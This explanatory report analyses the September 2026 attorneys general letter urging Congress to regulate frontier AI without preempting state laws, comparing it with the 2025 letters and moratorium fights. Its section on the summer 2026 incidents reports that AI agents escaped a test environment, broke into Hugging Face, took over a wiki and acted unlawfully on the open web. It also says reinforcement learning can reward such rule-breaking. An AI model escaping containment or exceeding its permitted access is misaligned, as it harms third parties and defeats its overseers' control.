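# The September 2026 attorneys general letter against federal preemption of state AI laws, compared with earlier letters

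## What is federal preemption, and what part do state attorneys general play in it?

On 24 September 2026, the attorneys general of 24 states, the District of Columbia and American Samoa released a letter asking Congress to regulate the artificial intelligence (AI) industry immediately. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026), they insisted that any such law include a "prohibition on preemption of state laws" and give state officials full authority to enforce the federal rules. Federal law overrides state law where the two conflict, so without such a prohibition, a new federal AI statute could invalidate existing state AI laws even if it doesn't mention them.

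### How federal law displaces state law

Federal preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law on the same matter. It comes from the Supremacy Clause in Article VI of the Constitution, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" and requires state judges to follow it even when their own state's law conflicts with it. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) divides the Supreme Court's cases into express preemption, where Congress writes the displacement into the statute, and implied preemption, where judges infer it from the statute's structure and purpose. Implied preemption can be either field preemption or conflict preemption.

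The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 is a good example of express preemption. It bars states from enforcing any law "related to a price, route, or service of an air carrier", which ended their power to regulate fares on flights within their own borders. How much state law a statute preempts depends heavily on its wording. The Supreme Court reads "related to" very broadly, but it reads "covering", the word in the federal railroad safety statute, more narrowly. In a case about a collision at a level crossing, the Court held that federal speed limits preempted the claim that the train was going too fast, but that federal law did not preempt the claim that the crossing lacked adequate warning devices.

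Field preemption applies even when a statute doesn't expressly displace state law. Courts find it when the federal scheme is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that they conclude Congress left the states no room to regulate. Aircraft noise is one such field, so a town cannot set its own noise limits for jets overhead. Within the field, even a state rule that agrees with the federal one is preempted. The limits of a field are less clear. Nuclear safety is also a federal field, yet the Supreme Court allowed California to delay new nuclear plants until there was somewhere to put the spent fuel, because the state's concern was economic. The Court also upheld punitive damages against a nuclear laboratory over an employee's plutonium contamination.

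The argument that Congress meant to occupy a field starts from a detailed federal scheme, though the Court has warned that detail alone does not prove it. The attorneys general want such a scheme, with federal safety testing and a government-led response to incidents. If Congress passed one and did not mention state law, an AI company facing a state lawsuit could cite the scheme as evidence that Congress meant to displace state law.

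The Court has illustrated conflict preemption with a federal law that forbids the sale of avocados with more than 7% oil and a state law that forbids the sale of avocados with less than 8%. No avocado can satisfy both, so the state law is preempted. The Court has since found it "impossible" to comply with both federal and state law in much less clear-cut cases. A maker of generic drugs must use the same label as the brand-name drug and cannot change it alone, so the Court threw out state lawsuits over missing warnings. It rejected the arguments that the company could have asked the Food and Drug Administration for help or stopped selling the drug.

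State law can also conflict with federal law by getting in the way of what Congress was trying to do, even where a company could obey both. In *Geier v. American Honda*, a plaintiff argued that a car without a driver's airbag was negligently designed. Federal rules at the time deliberately gave carmakers a choice among several kinds of restraint, and the Court held that the lawsuit would defeat the purpose of giving them that choice. Eleven years later, it allowed a similar suit over a rear seatbelt in a Mazda because giving carmakers a choice of belts was not a significant aim of the federal rule. Justices Thomas and Gorsuch have called for the Court to give up this kind of reasoning, but as of 2023 they were in the minority.

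*Geier* shows that Congress can write a narrow preemption clause and still end up with broad preemption. The Court agreed that the preemption clause in the car safety law did not cover this kind of lawsuit, but held that federal law preempted the suit anyway.

If Congress says nothing about preemption, states may still have some protection. The National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG), to which the state attorneys general belong, says that courts begin with a presumption that federal law does not preempt state law. But according to the Congressional Research Service, the Supreme Court has invoked this presumption inconsistently and has decided a string of cases against state law without mentioning it. In 2016 the Court suggested that the presumption does not apply where a statute has an express preemption clause, and lower courts have since disagreed about what it meant. The Congressional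 Research Service's account is better supported because it names the decisions, so states that want to keep their AI laws would be unwise to rely on the presumption.

### Floors, ceilings, moratoriums and savings clauses

When Congress does address state law directly, it has a few standard devices.

A *floor* is a federal minimum standard that states may exceed. For example, the federal statute on electronic fund transfers overrides inconsistent state laws, but a state law that protects consumers better does not count as inconsistent. State AG Report's *Bipartisan AGs Urge Congress to Shut Down Federal AI Preemption* describes a letter in which California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, argued that any federal AI law should be a floor and not a ceiling.

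A *ceiling* is a federal standard that states may not exceed. The usual wording forbids state requirements "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones. A clause of this kind in the federal meat inspection statute preempted California slaughterhouse rules, even though a slaughterhouse could have complied with both sets of rules. A state legislature that finds a federal rule too weak can add to it if the rule is a floor, but has to persuade Congress to change it if the rule is a ceiling.

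A *moratorium* is a fixed-term federal ban on states making or enforcing AI laws. A ceiling comes with a federal rule that companies must obey, but a moratorium need not, so there may be no AI-specific rule from either level of government while it lasts. A moratorium is worded like an order to state legislatures, which raises a constitutional problem because the Supreme Court has held that Congress may regulate individuals but may not command states. The Court avoided this problem with the airline statute, which is also worded as a command ("no State shall enact or enforce"), by reading it as giving airlines a right to operate free of state rules. Courts would presumably have to read a bar on state AI laws as giving AI companies a similar right.

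A *savings clause* is a provision in a federal statute that leaves certain state laws in force. A common wording is that "nothing in" the statute "may be construed to preempt or supersede" some class of state law. Congress has used this wording for programmes that promote beef, cut flowers and Hass avocados. The effect of a savings clause depends greatly on its wording (Duke University, 2022), and courts have sometimes found the state law preempted despite the clause.

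### What an attorney general does, and what preemption takes away

An attorney general is the chief legal officer of a state or territory. NAAG's *What Attorneys General Do* lists the usual duties: advising state agencies and the legislature, representing the state in court, bringing civil suits for it, proposing legislation, and advocating for the public in areas such as consumer protection and antitrust. The job is political as well as legal. Voters elect the attorney general in 43 states, by NAAG's count, and in the District of Columbia, Guam and the Northern Mariana Islands. The governor appoints the attorney general in five states, including New Jersey and Hawaii. The legislature makes the choice in Maine, and the state supreme court does in Tennessee.

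Consumer protection is the duty that matters most for AI. State laws against unfair and deceptive practices apply to businesses generally, including car dealers and landlords. The Illinois Attorney General has pointed out to Congress that they also apply to AI tools and services. An attorney general who believes that a chatbot company has misled its customers can therefore sue without waiting for the legislature to pass an AI statute.

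Preemption can invalidate the AI statutes that state legislatures have passed, and it can stop attorneys general from using general laws, some of them far older than the AI industry, against AI companies. The law firm Kelley Drye wrote about the 2025 proposals in Congress in *State AGs Push Back (Again) Against Proposed State Law AI Ban*, explaining that a ban would keep attorneys general from enforcing current laws and states from making new ones.

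Preemption has already stopped states from applying general laws to airlines. In 1987 NAAG adopted guidelines on airline advertising, which explained how existing state laws on deception applied to fare advertisements and did not purport to create new law. The following year the attorneys general of seven states wrote to the major airlines that failing to disclose surcharges broke those laws, and Texas gave several airlines formal notice that it intended to sue. Before Texas sued, the airlines went to federal court and won an injunction against the state, which the trial judge later extended to 33 other states.

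The case reached the Supreme Court as *Morales v. Trans World Airlines, Inc.* (1992). Texas argued that a general law against deceiving customers is not an airline law. The Court disagreed, five to three. It reasoned that rules about how an airline may advertise a fare affect how it can sell tickets, and so affect the fare, and the 1978 Act barred states from enforcing any law relating to fares. The states lost even though Congress had never repealed the older savings clause that had let them police airline advertising before 1978.

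Texas kept its consumer protection law but could no longer use it against deceptive fare advertisements, which the federal Department of Transportation would police instead. In a similar later case, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Airline Deregulation Act of 1978* (2023), members of American Airlines' frequent-flyer programme could sue for breach of contract over retroactive changes to its terms, but not under the Illinois consumer fraud statute. However, the Court remarked in *Morales* that state laws against gambling and prostitution would still apply to airlines because, unlike laws on deceptive fare advertising, they affect fares too remotely to be preempted.

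In August 2022, thirty years after *Morales*, 38 attorneys general wrote to Congress that the Department of Transportation was not protecting passengers adequately. They asked for authority, which only Congress could give them, to enforce both state and federal consumer protection law against airlines.

Whether a federal AI law would do the same depends on its wording. A clause that covered only state statutes written specifically about AI might leave general consumer law in force. But a bar on state laws "related to" AI would give companies grounds to argue for the reading that the airlines won, and AI is now part of so many products that it is hard to say which consumer cases would be too remote from it to be preempted.

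The 2022 letter also shows that state attorneys general can ask Congress for two separate powers. One is to keep enforcing state law, and the other is *concurrent enforcement*, the power, shared with a federal agency, to sue under a federal statute. Congress can grant either without the other. It could leave every state AI law in place and let only a federal agency enforce the new federal rules, or it could override the state laws and let attorneys general enforce the federal ones. An attorney general with only concurrent enforcement could still sue, but only under rules written by Congress.

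### How a coalition letter works

A multistate sign-on letter is a single text that several attorneys general sign and send to Congress, a federal agency or a company. It has no legal force. Congress need not act on it or answer it, and signing does not commit an attorney general to bring a case. NAAG describes such letters as a way to voice support or dissent and to make recommendations. They are routine, and attorneys general also use them to resist preemption on subjects other than AI. For example, 44 attorneys general signed a letter against the KIDS Act, a children's online safety bill, arguing that it would limit what states could do.

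Attorneys general or their staff draft the letters, and NAAG organises the discussion calls and collects the signatures, as Kelley Drye explains. Under the procedure that NAAG (2026) set out in May, a letter needs at least two Democratic and two Republican sponsors before NAAG will circulate it, and other offices then get at least ten business days to join. Once the letter goes out, any change to the text, even a grammatical correction, voids every signature and means starting again. An attorney general who likes most of a letter must therefore sign it as written or not at all. An office whose name is missing may object to one paragraph, or may not have got round to signing.

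If a letter has at least 36 signatures by the deadline, NAAG sends it on NAAG letterhead. Otherwise, NAAG returns it to the sponsors, who may send it themselves under their own state seals. NAAG has 56 member offices, covering the 50 states, the District of Columbia and the territories, so the threshold is a little under two-thirds of the membership. The November 2025 letter, which opposed putting a moratorium on state AI laws into the annual defense bill, had 36 signers, and NAAG's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban* confirms that the association sent it on their behalf. The September 2026 letter had 26 signers, ten short of the threshold.

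## What did the September 2026 letter ask Congress to do?

The attorneys general dated their letter 23 September 2026 and released it the next day. They sent it to House Speaker Mike Johnson, House Minority Leader Hakeem Jeffries, Senate Majority Leader John Thune, and Senate Minority Leader Chuck Schumer. New York Attorney General Letitia James led the coalition, as the newsletter Connecticut Daily Intel reported in *Connecticut and Other States Urge Congress to Regulate AI* (2026).

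The attorneys general asked Congress for "comprehensive federal regulation and safety protocols" for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI* (2026) quotes their reason, which is that unchecked AI "could soon threaten our financial system, critical infrastructure, and national security". They added that they were already working to hold the companies that build these models accountable under existing state laws. So from the start they presented federal regulation as an addition to the states' own work.

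### The incidents of summer 2026

The letter centres on an attack on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and tools. Hugging Face reported on 16 July that an unknown party was attacking it. Within a week OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, acknowledged that the attackers were its own AI agents. Agents are programs that use an AI model to carry out long tasks with little supervision. These agents had got out of a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. The attorneys general wrote that OpenAI knew what the agents could do and failed to monitor them adequately.

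The attorneys general's offices differ slightly in how they describe the legal status of the agents' actions. The Illinois Attorney General wrote that the actions would "likely" have been criminal if a person had carried them out. Oregon's release omitted "likely", as did Michigan's, which The Alpena News published as *Attorney General Nessel calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (2026). Illinois's wording is more defensible because computer crimes usually depend on what the intruder knew and intended, and it is unclear how to apply that to a program.

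An earlier letter, if accurate, gives some support to the complaint about monitoring. In early August, 15 Republican attorneys general led by Iowa's Brenna Bird wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, demanding that the company preserve its records and halt certain high-risk cybersecurity tests. They cited an interim report from Hugging Face, which counted more than 17,000 actions by the attacker. They also wrote that Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and contacted the FBI before OpenAI, which was running the test, realised that its own technology was responsible. OpenAI announced its own review, with help from outside advisers and oversight from its board's safety committee, and promised to publish the results.

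After the Hugging Face attack, two more American companies, Anthropic (which makes the Claude models) and Meta (which owns Facebook), acknowledged incidents of their own. The attorneys general wrote that agents in these incidents got onto the open web and acted dangerously and unlawfully there. They added that at least one Chinese lab had reported something similar.

The attorneys general blamed all of this on reinforcement learning, a training method in which a lab rewards a model for reaching a goal and penalises it for failing. If the reward depends only on the result, a model that reaches the goal gets the same reward whether or not it breaks rules, and training can favour breaking them. The attorneys general wrote that the industry had known about this behaviour for years. Their explanation is simplified, since a lab can also penalise the rule-breaking it catches. But it matters to their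 request because, if the cause is a training method the whole industry uses, suing OpenAI would not fix the problem, and a rule covering every lab makes more sense.

### Why the labs will not act fast enough alone

The attorneys general accepted that the labs might be able to prevent these harms without new laws, but they argued that the labs' incentives made it "unlikely that they will act with sufficient speed or effectiveness".

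The attorneys general drew their evidence mainly from OpenAI's public statements. OpenAI first said that a few agents had gone "to extreme lengths" to meet a narrow goal in a test. Outside researchers then found that a "swarm" of more than 1,200 OpenAI agents had been collaborating on more complex projects as early as May, about two months before the attack on Hugging Face. The attorneys general also wrote that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki website, and that the company disclosed this only after news reports appeared.

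This is better evidence that OpenAI was slow to inform the public than that it was slow to fix the problem, since a company can fix a fault quickly and say little about it. OpenAI's first account may also have been honest, and the company may not yet have known how much its agents had done. That would hardly be reassuring, and it would still be a reason for someone outside the company to investigate.

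The attorneys general then quoted people in the industry who also wanted limits. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist at OpenAI, wrote that the growth of AI systems must be "constrained by our confidence in safety". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that international coordination on AI development "will require government support". The Michigan release also quotes OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, who called for "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation".

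They also quoted Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science. Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. Hubinger had written that month that there was no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and put the chance that AI could kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. That estimate is his own judgement and can't be measured. His warning helps explain why a letter prompted by computer break-ins also asks for international action on superintelligence.

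These quotations support federal regulation well, but not the attorneys general's demand that state laws survive. Pachocki was writing about how fast to build AI, and Amodei about coordination between countries. OpenAI's call for "national" regulation is equally compatible with a federal law that leaves state laws alone and one that preempts them. A company could agree with everything the attorneys general wrote about the danger and still want federal law to stop states from setting stricter rules.

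### What they want the federal government to do

The attorneys general want federal oversight of safety testing and standards, led by experts in AI model safety and based on "consistent performance benchmarks". Benchmarks are fixed tests for comparing models. If every lab ran the same tests, a regulator could tell whether one company's model was more dangerous than another's, which is hard when each company picks its own. The attorneys general don't specify which agency would be responsible, or whether it could stop a company from releasing a model that failed. Their description could fit laws as different as one that only made companies publish their test results and one that made them get a licence.

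The request on incidents is more definite. The attorneys general want a "uniform and transparent" government-led response that ends in public findings, so that the rest of the industry can learn from what went wrong. Aviation works roughly this way. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates a crash and publishes its findings, which other airlines and manufacturers can act on. After the Hugging Face attack, by contrast, OpenAI was reviewing its own conduct, with its own board in charge. Under the proposal, OpenAI would no longer decide what the public learns about such an incident.

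They also asked for "safety infrastructure" and experienced leaders who could make critical safety decisions "unburdened by profit maximization". These leaders could work in government or inside the companies, but the second seems more likely because the companies are under pressure to make a profit. If so, Congress would have to regulate how AI companies run themselves, perhaps by requiring a safety chief whose decisions about releasing a model the chief executive could not overrule.

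The attorneys general demand international cooperation to "pace AI advancement" and to prevent harmful superintelligence. Of all the letter's requests, this is the one states could least satisfy on their own, because the Constitution forbids them to make treaties and a state that slowed down the labs within its borders would have no control over labs in China. It is also the most ambitious request, since Congress has authority over American companies but not over other governments.

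Connecticut Daily Intel lists one more demand, for safeguards against anticompetitive behaviour, which is not among the five in the Illinois release. Some of the other demands could reduce competition. Companies that agree to slow down could also use the agreement to keep prices up, and testing rules that a very large company can easily meet may ruin a small competitor. The attorneys general could reasonably have had either problem in mind, since their offices also enforce antitrust law.

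### The demand about state law

The Illinois release ends its list of what any federal AI law must include with a "prohibition on preemption of state laws" and a demand that "state officials" have full authority to enforce the federal rules. Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, makes the same demand near the top of his release, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (2026), which says federal legislation "must not preempt state AI regulation" and must let state attorneys general enforce the federal rules.

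The two offices are describing the same letter, but a court could read their wordings quite differently if either ended up in a statute. "State laws" includes general consumer protection law, while "state AI regulation" might cover only laws written about AI. Under the narrower wording, a company sued over a misleading chatbot could argue that Congress had preserved the state's AI statute but not its consumer protection law, the kind of law that *Morales* barred Texas from using against airlines. The attorneys general wrote that they were using "existing state laws" against the labs, so the broader Illinois wording is probably closer to what they want.

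The Illinois wording and Ellison's also differ on who could enforce the federal rules. Ellison mentioned only "state attorneys general". The Illinois wording is "state officials", so Congress might also let a state agency with expertise in technology or emergencies enforce the rules.

### The state laws at stake

The attorneys general cited existing laws in three of their own states: California, New York and Illinois.

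California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025) names in its report on an earlier coalition letter. Since 2026, it has required major developers such as OpenAI to explain how they plan to mitigate catastrophic risks from their most advanced models, according to Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025). As enacted in 2025, the Act also gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and much less time if lives are in immediate danger. The state attorney general can sue a large developer that breaks these rules for up to $1 million per violation. Other California rules that begin in 2026 require companies to disclose information about their training data and provide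 ways to detect AI-generated content. A ban on all state AI laws would remove those rules too, but a federal law that displaced only rules about catastrophic risk would not.

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's. The third law is in Illinois, whose attorney general, Kwame Raoul, signed the letter.

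In the summer of 2026, a 72-hour reporting rule might have done little about the Hugging Face attack, because a company cannot report an escape it has not noticed, and Hugging Face apparently noticed first. The German wiki takeover is a better case for the rule. If it counted as a critical safety incident and OpenAI knew about it, New York would have been entitled to a report within three days, whether or not a journalist had found out.

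These laws are also in slight tension with the demand for a "uniform" federal response to incidents. A developer would have to report a serious incident to New York and, on a different timetable, to California, and might also have to report it to whatever federal body Congress created. The attorneys general's demands are still consistent if "uniform" describes how the federal government investigates and publishes, while the states keep collecting their own reports. But the system would not be uniform for companies, and those that complain about a patchwork of state laws have this sort of duplication in mind.

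### Keeping state law and enforcing federal law

In the September 2026 letter, attorneys general asked Congress to let them keep using state law and enforce federal law alongside the federal government. They had sought both powers over airlines in 2022.

Suppose Congress required every developer to report serious incidents to a federal agency within 30 days. If Congress kept state law in place but let only the agency enforce the federal deadline, New York could still sue a company that missed its own 72-hour deadline, but it could not enforce the federal one. If Congress instead overrode state law but let states enforce the federal rule, New York could sue a company that failed to report within 30 days, but it could no longer require a report within 72 hours.

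Congress has made both choices before. The Federal Trade Commission Act forbids unfair and deceptive practices and leaves enforcement to the commission, while states keep their own laws against the same practices. The 2003 federal spam law, known as CAN-SPAM, displaced most state laws written specifically about commercial email but let state attorneys general sue under the federal rules.

The two requests also matter to different signers for different reasons. California and New York already have frontier AI statutes to protect. Attorneys general in states without such statutes would still worry about losing the ability to use general consumer law, but they have more to gain from the power to sue under federal rules, because those rules would provide standards that their legislatures never passed. Asking for both is therefore a sensible way to keep a coalition together.

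Some attorneys general wanted enforcement powers well before this letter. Colorado's Phil Weiser, who signed it, had written separately to the same four congressional leaders about a proposed moratorium. That earlier letter, *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress RE*, repeats his view, held since 2019, that a federal privacy law should authorise state attorneys general to protect consumers, as the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 does in finance. Weiser assumes there that a federal law will exist and discusses who should enforce it.

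In 2026 attorneys general had a further reason to ask for their own enforcement authority. The Trump administration had so far rejected calls for federal AI regulation, Connecticut Daily Intel reported on the day of the release. If Congress passed a strong law anyway and gave enforcement to a federal agency alone, an administration that disliked the law could decline to enforce it, but attorneys general with that authority could still sue.

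### How individual signers presented the demand

James's statement about the letter was about "alarming reports of AI agents breaking containment" and the need for Congress to act swiftly. Someone who heard about the letter from her might not have realised that it mentioned preemption. A week earlier, she had already urged people who work in AI to report unsafe conduct through her office's whistleblower portal.

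Raoul's statement in the Illinois release was milder. He spoke of adapting cautiously to AI, protecting infrastructure and national security, and working across party lines. The release lists the prohibition on preemption among the demands, but he does not mention it in his statement.

Connecticut's William Tong called President Trump "worse than useless" and told Congress to "wake up" and protect jobs as well as public safety. He said Connecticut was doing all it could through its own legislation and lawsuits but needed "coherent, cohesive leadership from Washington". Washington State's Nick Brown made a similar argument in KIRO 7's *Wash. AG Nick Brown calls for checks on AI development from Congress* (2026). He said his state was working on greater protections under its own laws but needed bipartisan leadership from Congress, and warned of "potentially existential risks" if lawmakers did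 nothing. Both men were admitting that states cannot do this alone, and opponents of state AI laws could quote that against them. But the admission does not mean that states should stop acting, and neither man suggested that they should.

Ellison was the most direct about state power. He gave the demand its own line under his headline and compared AI with other things the government regulates to protect public health, "from aircraft to aspirin". The comparison supports the case for federal testing more than the case against preemption, because federal law has displaced much state law on aviation.

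Two other signers made the point about states in passing. Michigan's Dana Nessel wanted federal oversight that still let states protect their residents. Oregon's release, *Attorney General Rayfield Urges Congress to Set Safety Rules for Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026), quotes Dan Rayfield asking for real safety standards "without tying the hands of states that are ready to act".

The press mostly covered the letter as a call for regulation. ABC News and KIRO 7 both summarised the demands without mentioning preemption. Agents escaping from a test are more newsworthy than a clause about state law, but for a company deciding whether to support a federal bill, that clause could matter as much as the testing rules. On 30 September, six days after the release, California's Rob Bonta said his team was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic, as Cheng reported in *Rob Bonta* (2026).

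## What did the attorneys general oppose in their 2025 letters to Congress?

The attorneys general wrote to Congress twice in 2025 to oppose a moratorium on state AI laws. Each time, Republican leaders were trying to add one to a large bill that Congress was likely to pass for other reasons. In September 2026, by contrast, the attorneys general wanted Congress to pass an AI law.

### The ten-year moratorium

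The first attempt used the 2025 budget reconciliation bill, President Trump's package of tax breaks and spending cuts. Reconciliation lets the Senate pass a budget bill by a simple majority, whereas most bills need 60 of 100 votes to get past a filibuster. On 14 May 2025 the House Energy and Commerce Committee voted 29 to 24 to approve its part of the bill, which included the moratorium. Democrats were united against the moratorium, according to Inside Global Tech's *House Republicans Push for 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws* (2025), but the committee rejected an amendment from Frank Pallone of New Jersey to remove it.

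The committee's wording, which appears in Tech Policy Press' *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation*, would have barred states and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law regulating AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems". Before the full House voted, Republicans added an exemption for state laws with criminal penalties, partly so that states could keep prosecuting people over child sexual abuse material, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*.

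"Automated decision systems" was the widest of the three categories. The House text, reproduced in AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025), defines such a system as any computational process derived from AI, machine learning, data analytics or statistical modelling that produces a score, classification or recommendation and materially influences a human decision. A formula that a landlord uses to score applicants could qualify, even if it is decades old and has never been described as AI.

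In *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* (2025), Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, listed state laws that the moratorium would affect. They included Colorado's rules against discrimination by high-risk AI systems, Utah's requirement that certain businesses tell customers when they are dealing with AI, and bans on rent-setting algorithms in Philadelphia and Minneapolis. Seventeen states would have been unable to enforce the parts of their privacy laws that let people opt out of automated profiling. Because the moratorium exempted criminal penalties, a prosecutor could still have charged someone with spreading AI-generated sexual images, but the person in the images could not have sued under a state law written for such victims.

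Cantwell was campaigning against the moratorium, but most of her examples follow directly from its text. She also said that it stopped states only from enforcing AI laws, not from passing them. A legislature could have passed an AI law in 2026 and waited until 2035 to enforce it, though she doubted many would.

The same section of the bill gave the Department of Commerce $500 million to replace its old computer systems with commercial AI, but it did not replace these laws with any federal duties on AI companies. Existing federal law, such as the ban on deceptive practices, would still have applied to them. But California's requirement that developers publish information about their training data would have become unenforceable, and the bill had no equivalent.

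Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who helped draft the moratorium, said, "No one wants this to go on for ten years," and wanted Congress to use the time to write a national framework. He told a hearing on 21 May that state legislatures had helped block a federal privacy law because they felt "creative ownership" of their own privacy laws, and that a moratorium would prevent a repeat with AI. At the same hearing, Sean Heather of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, said that Europe would never let its member states regulate AI individually.

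Obernolte had a point, since every state that passes its own AI law has a law to defend when Congress tries to write a uniform one. But a moratorium also makes it easier for Congress to do nothing. Companies worried about a patchwork of state laws are among those pressing for a federal law, and a moratorium would have spared them that patchwork for ten years. Privacy Daily's *House Republican* (2025) reports that Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, opposed the moratorium for much the same reason, though she agreed that a patchwork was bad for business and consumers.

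### The May 2025 letter

On 16 May, two days after the committee vote, 40 attorneys general wrote to congressional leaders asking them to drop the moratorium. They listed the kinds of state law at risk, including those on AI-generated explicit images, deepfakes meant to mislead voters or consumers, rent-setting algorithms, spam calls, and disclosure to people dealing with an AI. They pointed out that legislatures run by both parties had passed such laws. Cantwell's examples support this point, as they come from Utah, Tennessee and Montana as well as California.

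The attorneys general mainly objected that Congress would be abdicating its own leadership on AI and forcing the states to abdicate theirs. The charge was fair, because the House bill would have removed state rules without putting federal ones in their place. A weaker federal law would at least have left the public with some rules, and people could have argued about whether the trade was worth it.

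The attorneys general said they would welcome "federal partnership" if Congress was willing to deal with AI seriously, referring to a comment that attorneys general had filed in 2023. They also acknowledged that AI raises some national security issues that are "uniquely federal".

The attorneys general did not say which issues those were. Export controls on AI chips would be an obvious example, and no state would object to leaving those to the federal government. But the concession could also cover a model that helps someone build a biological weapon, which is both a national security problem and the sort of catastrophic risk that California's frontier AI law covers. California did not enact that law until September 2025, so the attorneys general conceded very little in May. A company could now quote their words against the states that have since passed frontier AI laws.

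Obernolte replied to the letter within days. He said the drafters had exempted general laws, so states could keep enforcing their rules on deceptive business practices as long as those rules did not specifically target AI. He called the attorneys general's argument on this point "spurious".

The text that the House passed two days later supports him less than he suggested. Apart from criminal penalties, its exemption sets three conditions joined by "and", so a state law must meet all of them. A general ban on deception would probably meet the condition that a law treat AI like other systems that do the same job. But the law's "primary purpose and effect" must also be to help people adopt AI, for example by removing legal obstacles or streamlining permits, and no consumer fraud statute has that purpose.

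Obernolte could have argued instead that a general ban on deception does not regulate AI and so needs no exemption. This might well have persuaded a court, because "regulating" is narrower than "related to," the phrase in the airline statute. But the attorneys general had good reason not to rely on this argument, because Texas made a similar one about its own general law in *Morales* and lost.

Even if he was right, general consumer law would not have filled the gap. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, testified that traditional consumer protection law cannot deal with every harm specific to AI. A ban on deception doesn't normally require a company to assess a chatbot's risks before releasing it.

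### How the Senate removed the moratorium

The House passed the bill, with the moratorium included, by 215 votes to 214 on 22 May. In the Senate, the moratorium had to satisfy the Byrd Rule, which excludes provisions that are not mainly about the budget from reconciliation bills. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote it as a condition on federal money. According to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now*, states would have had to comply with what he now called a "temporary pause" to be eligible for additional funds from a federal broadband programme. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, decided that this version satisfied the Byrd Rule.

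In principle, Cruz's version was milder than the House's because a state could turn down the money and keep enforcing its laws, but how much a state would lose by doing so was disputed. The bill offered $500 million in new funds, but Democrats argued that the wording would also let the Department of Commerce take back some of the $42.45 billion already in the programme, as Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025) recounts. If they were right, a rural state that was counting on its share would have had little real choice.

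The most important senator was Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee. Her state had passed the ELVIS Act, which protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices, and she did not want the moratorium to block it. She and Cruz agreed on a compromise that would have cut the moratorium to five years and exempted some laws on child safety and performers' rights. Critics said the exemptions would not protect a state law that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Blackburn withdrew her support on the night of 30 June, citing "problems with the language", and joined Cantwell in an amendment to remove the provision.

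The Senate adopted their amendment 99 to 1 on 1 July. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against it. Trump signed the bill on 4 July without the moratorium.

Attorneys general later took some of the credit for defeating the proposal. North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Leads Bipartisan Coalition Opposing Potential Ban* (2025) says that a bipartisan group of them "successfully defeated" it. They certainly helped. Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* records that the attorneys general of Tennessee and Washington publicly discussed the moratorium with Blackburn and Cantwell on 18 June. But 17 Republican governors, state legislators from all 50 states, and parents who blamed online harms for their children's deaths also opposed the moratorium, so it is hard to say how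 much difference a letter made.

The vote also makes opposition to preemption look stronger than it was. Cruz himself voted to remove the provision after his compromise collapsed. He claimed that the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had stayed with it, and even Jim Steyer, whose children's advocacy group Common Sense Media opposed the moratorium, said that just hours earlier it had looked as if it might survive (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). Blackburn objected partly because she wanted federal rules first. She had said in May that Congress could not call for a moratorium until it had passed a preemptive federal law. A senator who holds that view might well vote for preemption if it came with federal rules.

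Obernolte now accepts the attorneys general's main objection from May 2025, that Congress should not remove state rules without supplying its own. In February 2026 he said that preemption and federal regulation should come in the same legislation, and described the moratorium as "a messaging amendment" that he had never expected to get out of committee, according to Route Fifty's *AI moratorium was never a ‘long-term solution,’ lawmaker says* (2026). When it was proposed, however, he defended it as a serious budget measure. He still disagrees with the attorneys general about how much room a federal law should leave the states.

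### The attempt to use the defense bill

In November 2025, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise tried to get preemption of state AI laws into the National Defense Authorization Act. Congress passes this defense bill every year, so a provision that could not pass alone may get through as part of it. Neither the House nor the Senate had included preemption in the version it passed. Scalise did not publish any text, so nobody outside the negotiations could know how long the ban would last or which laws it would cover. MacKenzie, speaking for the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained about the lack of text in *Last-Minute AI Law Preemption May Sneak into the NDAA*.

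This time Trump publicly backed the effort. On 18 November he called on Congress to replace 50 state regimes with "one Federal Standard", either in the defense bill or in a separate one, and warned that China would otherwise catch up. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had also called for national standards. The White House was drafting an executive order against state AI laws in case Congress did not act.

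California's Rob Bonta wrote to the four congressional leaders on his own on 21 November. He spent most of the letter defending state experimentation (California Attorney General, 2025). He cited California's new reporting rules for frontier AI and its efforts to protect children from "potentially deadly interactions with chatbots". He added that his office had already advised AI companies they must obey the state's older laws on consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. He also told Congress to concentrate on national defence and not let the AI industry use the bill to escape state law.

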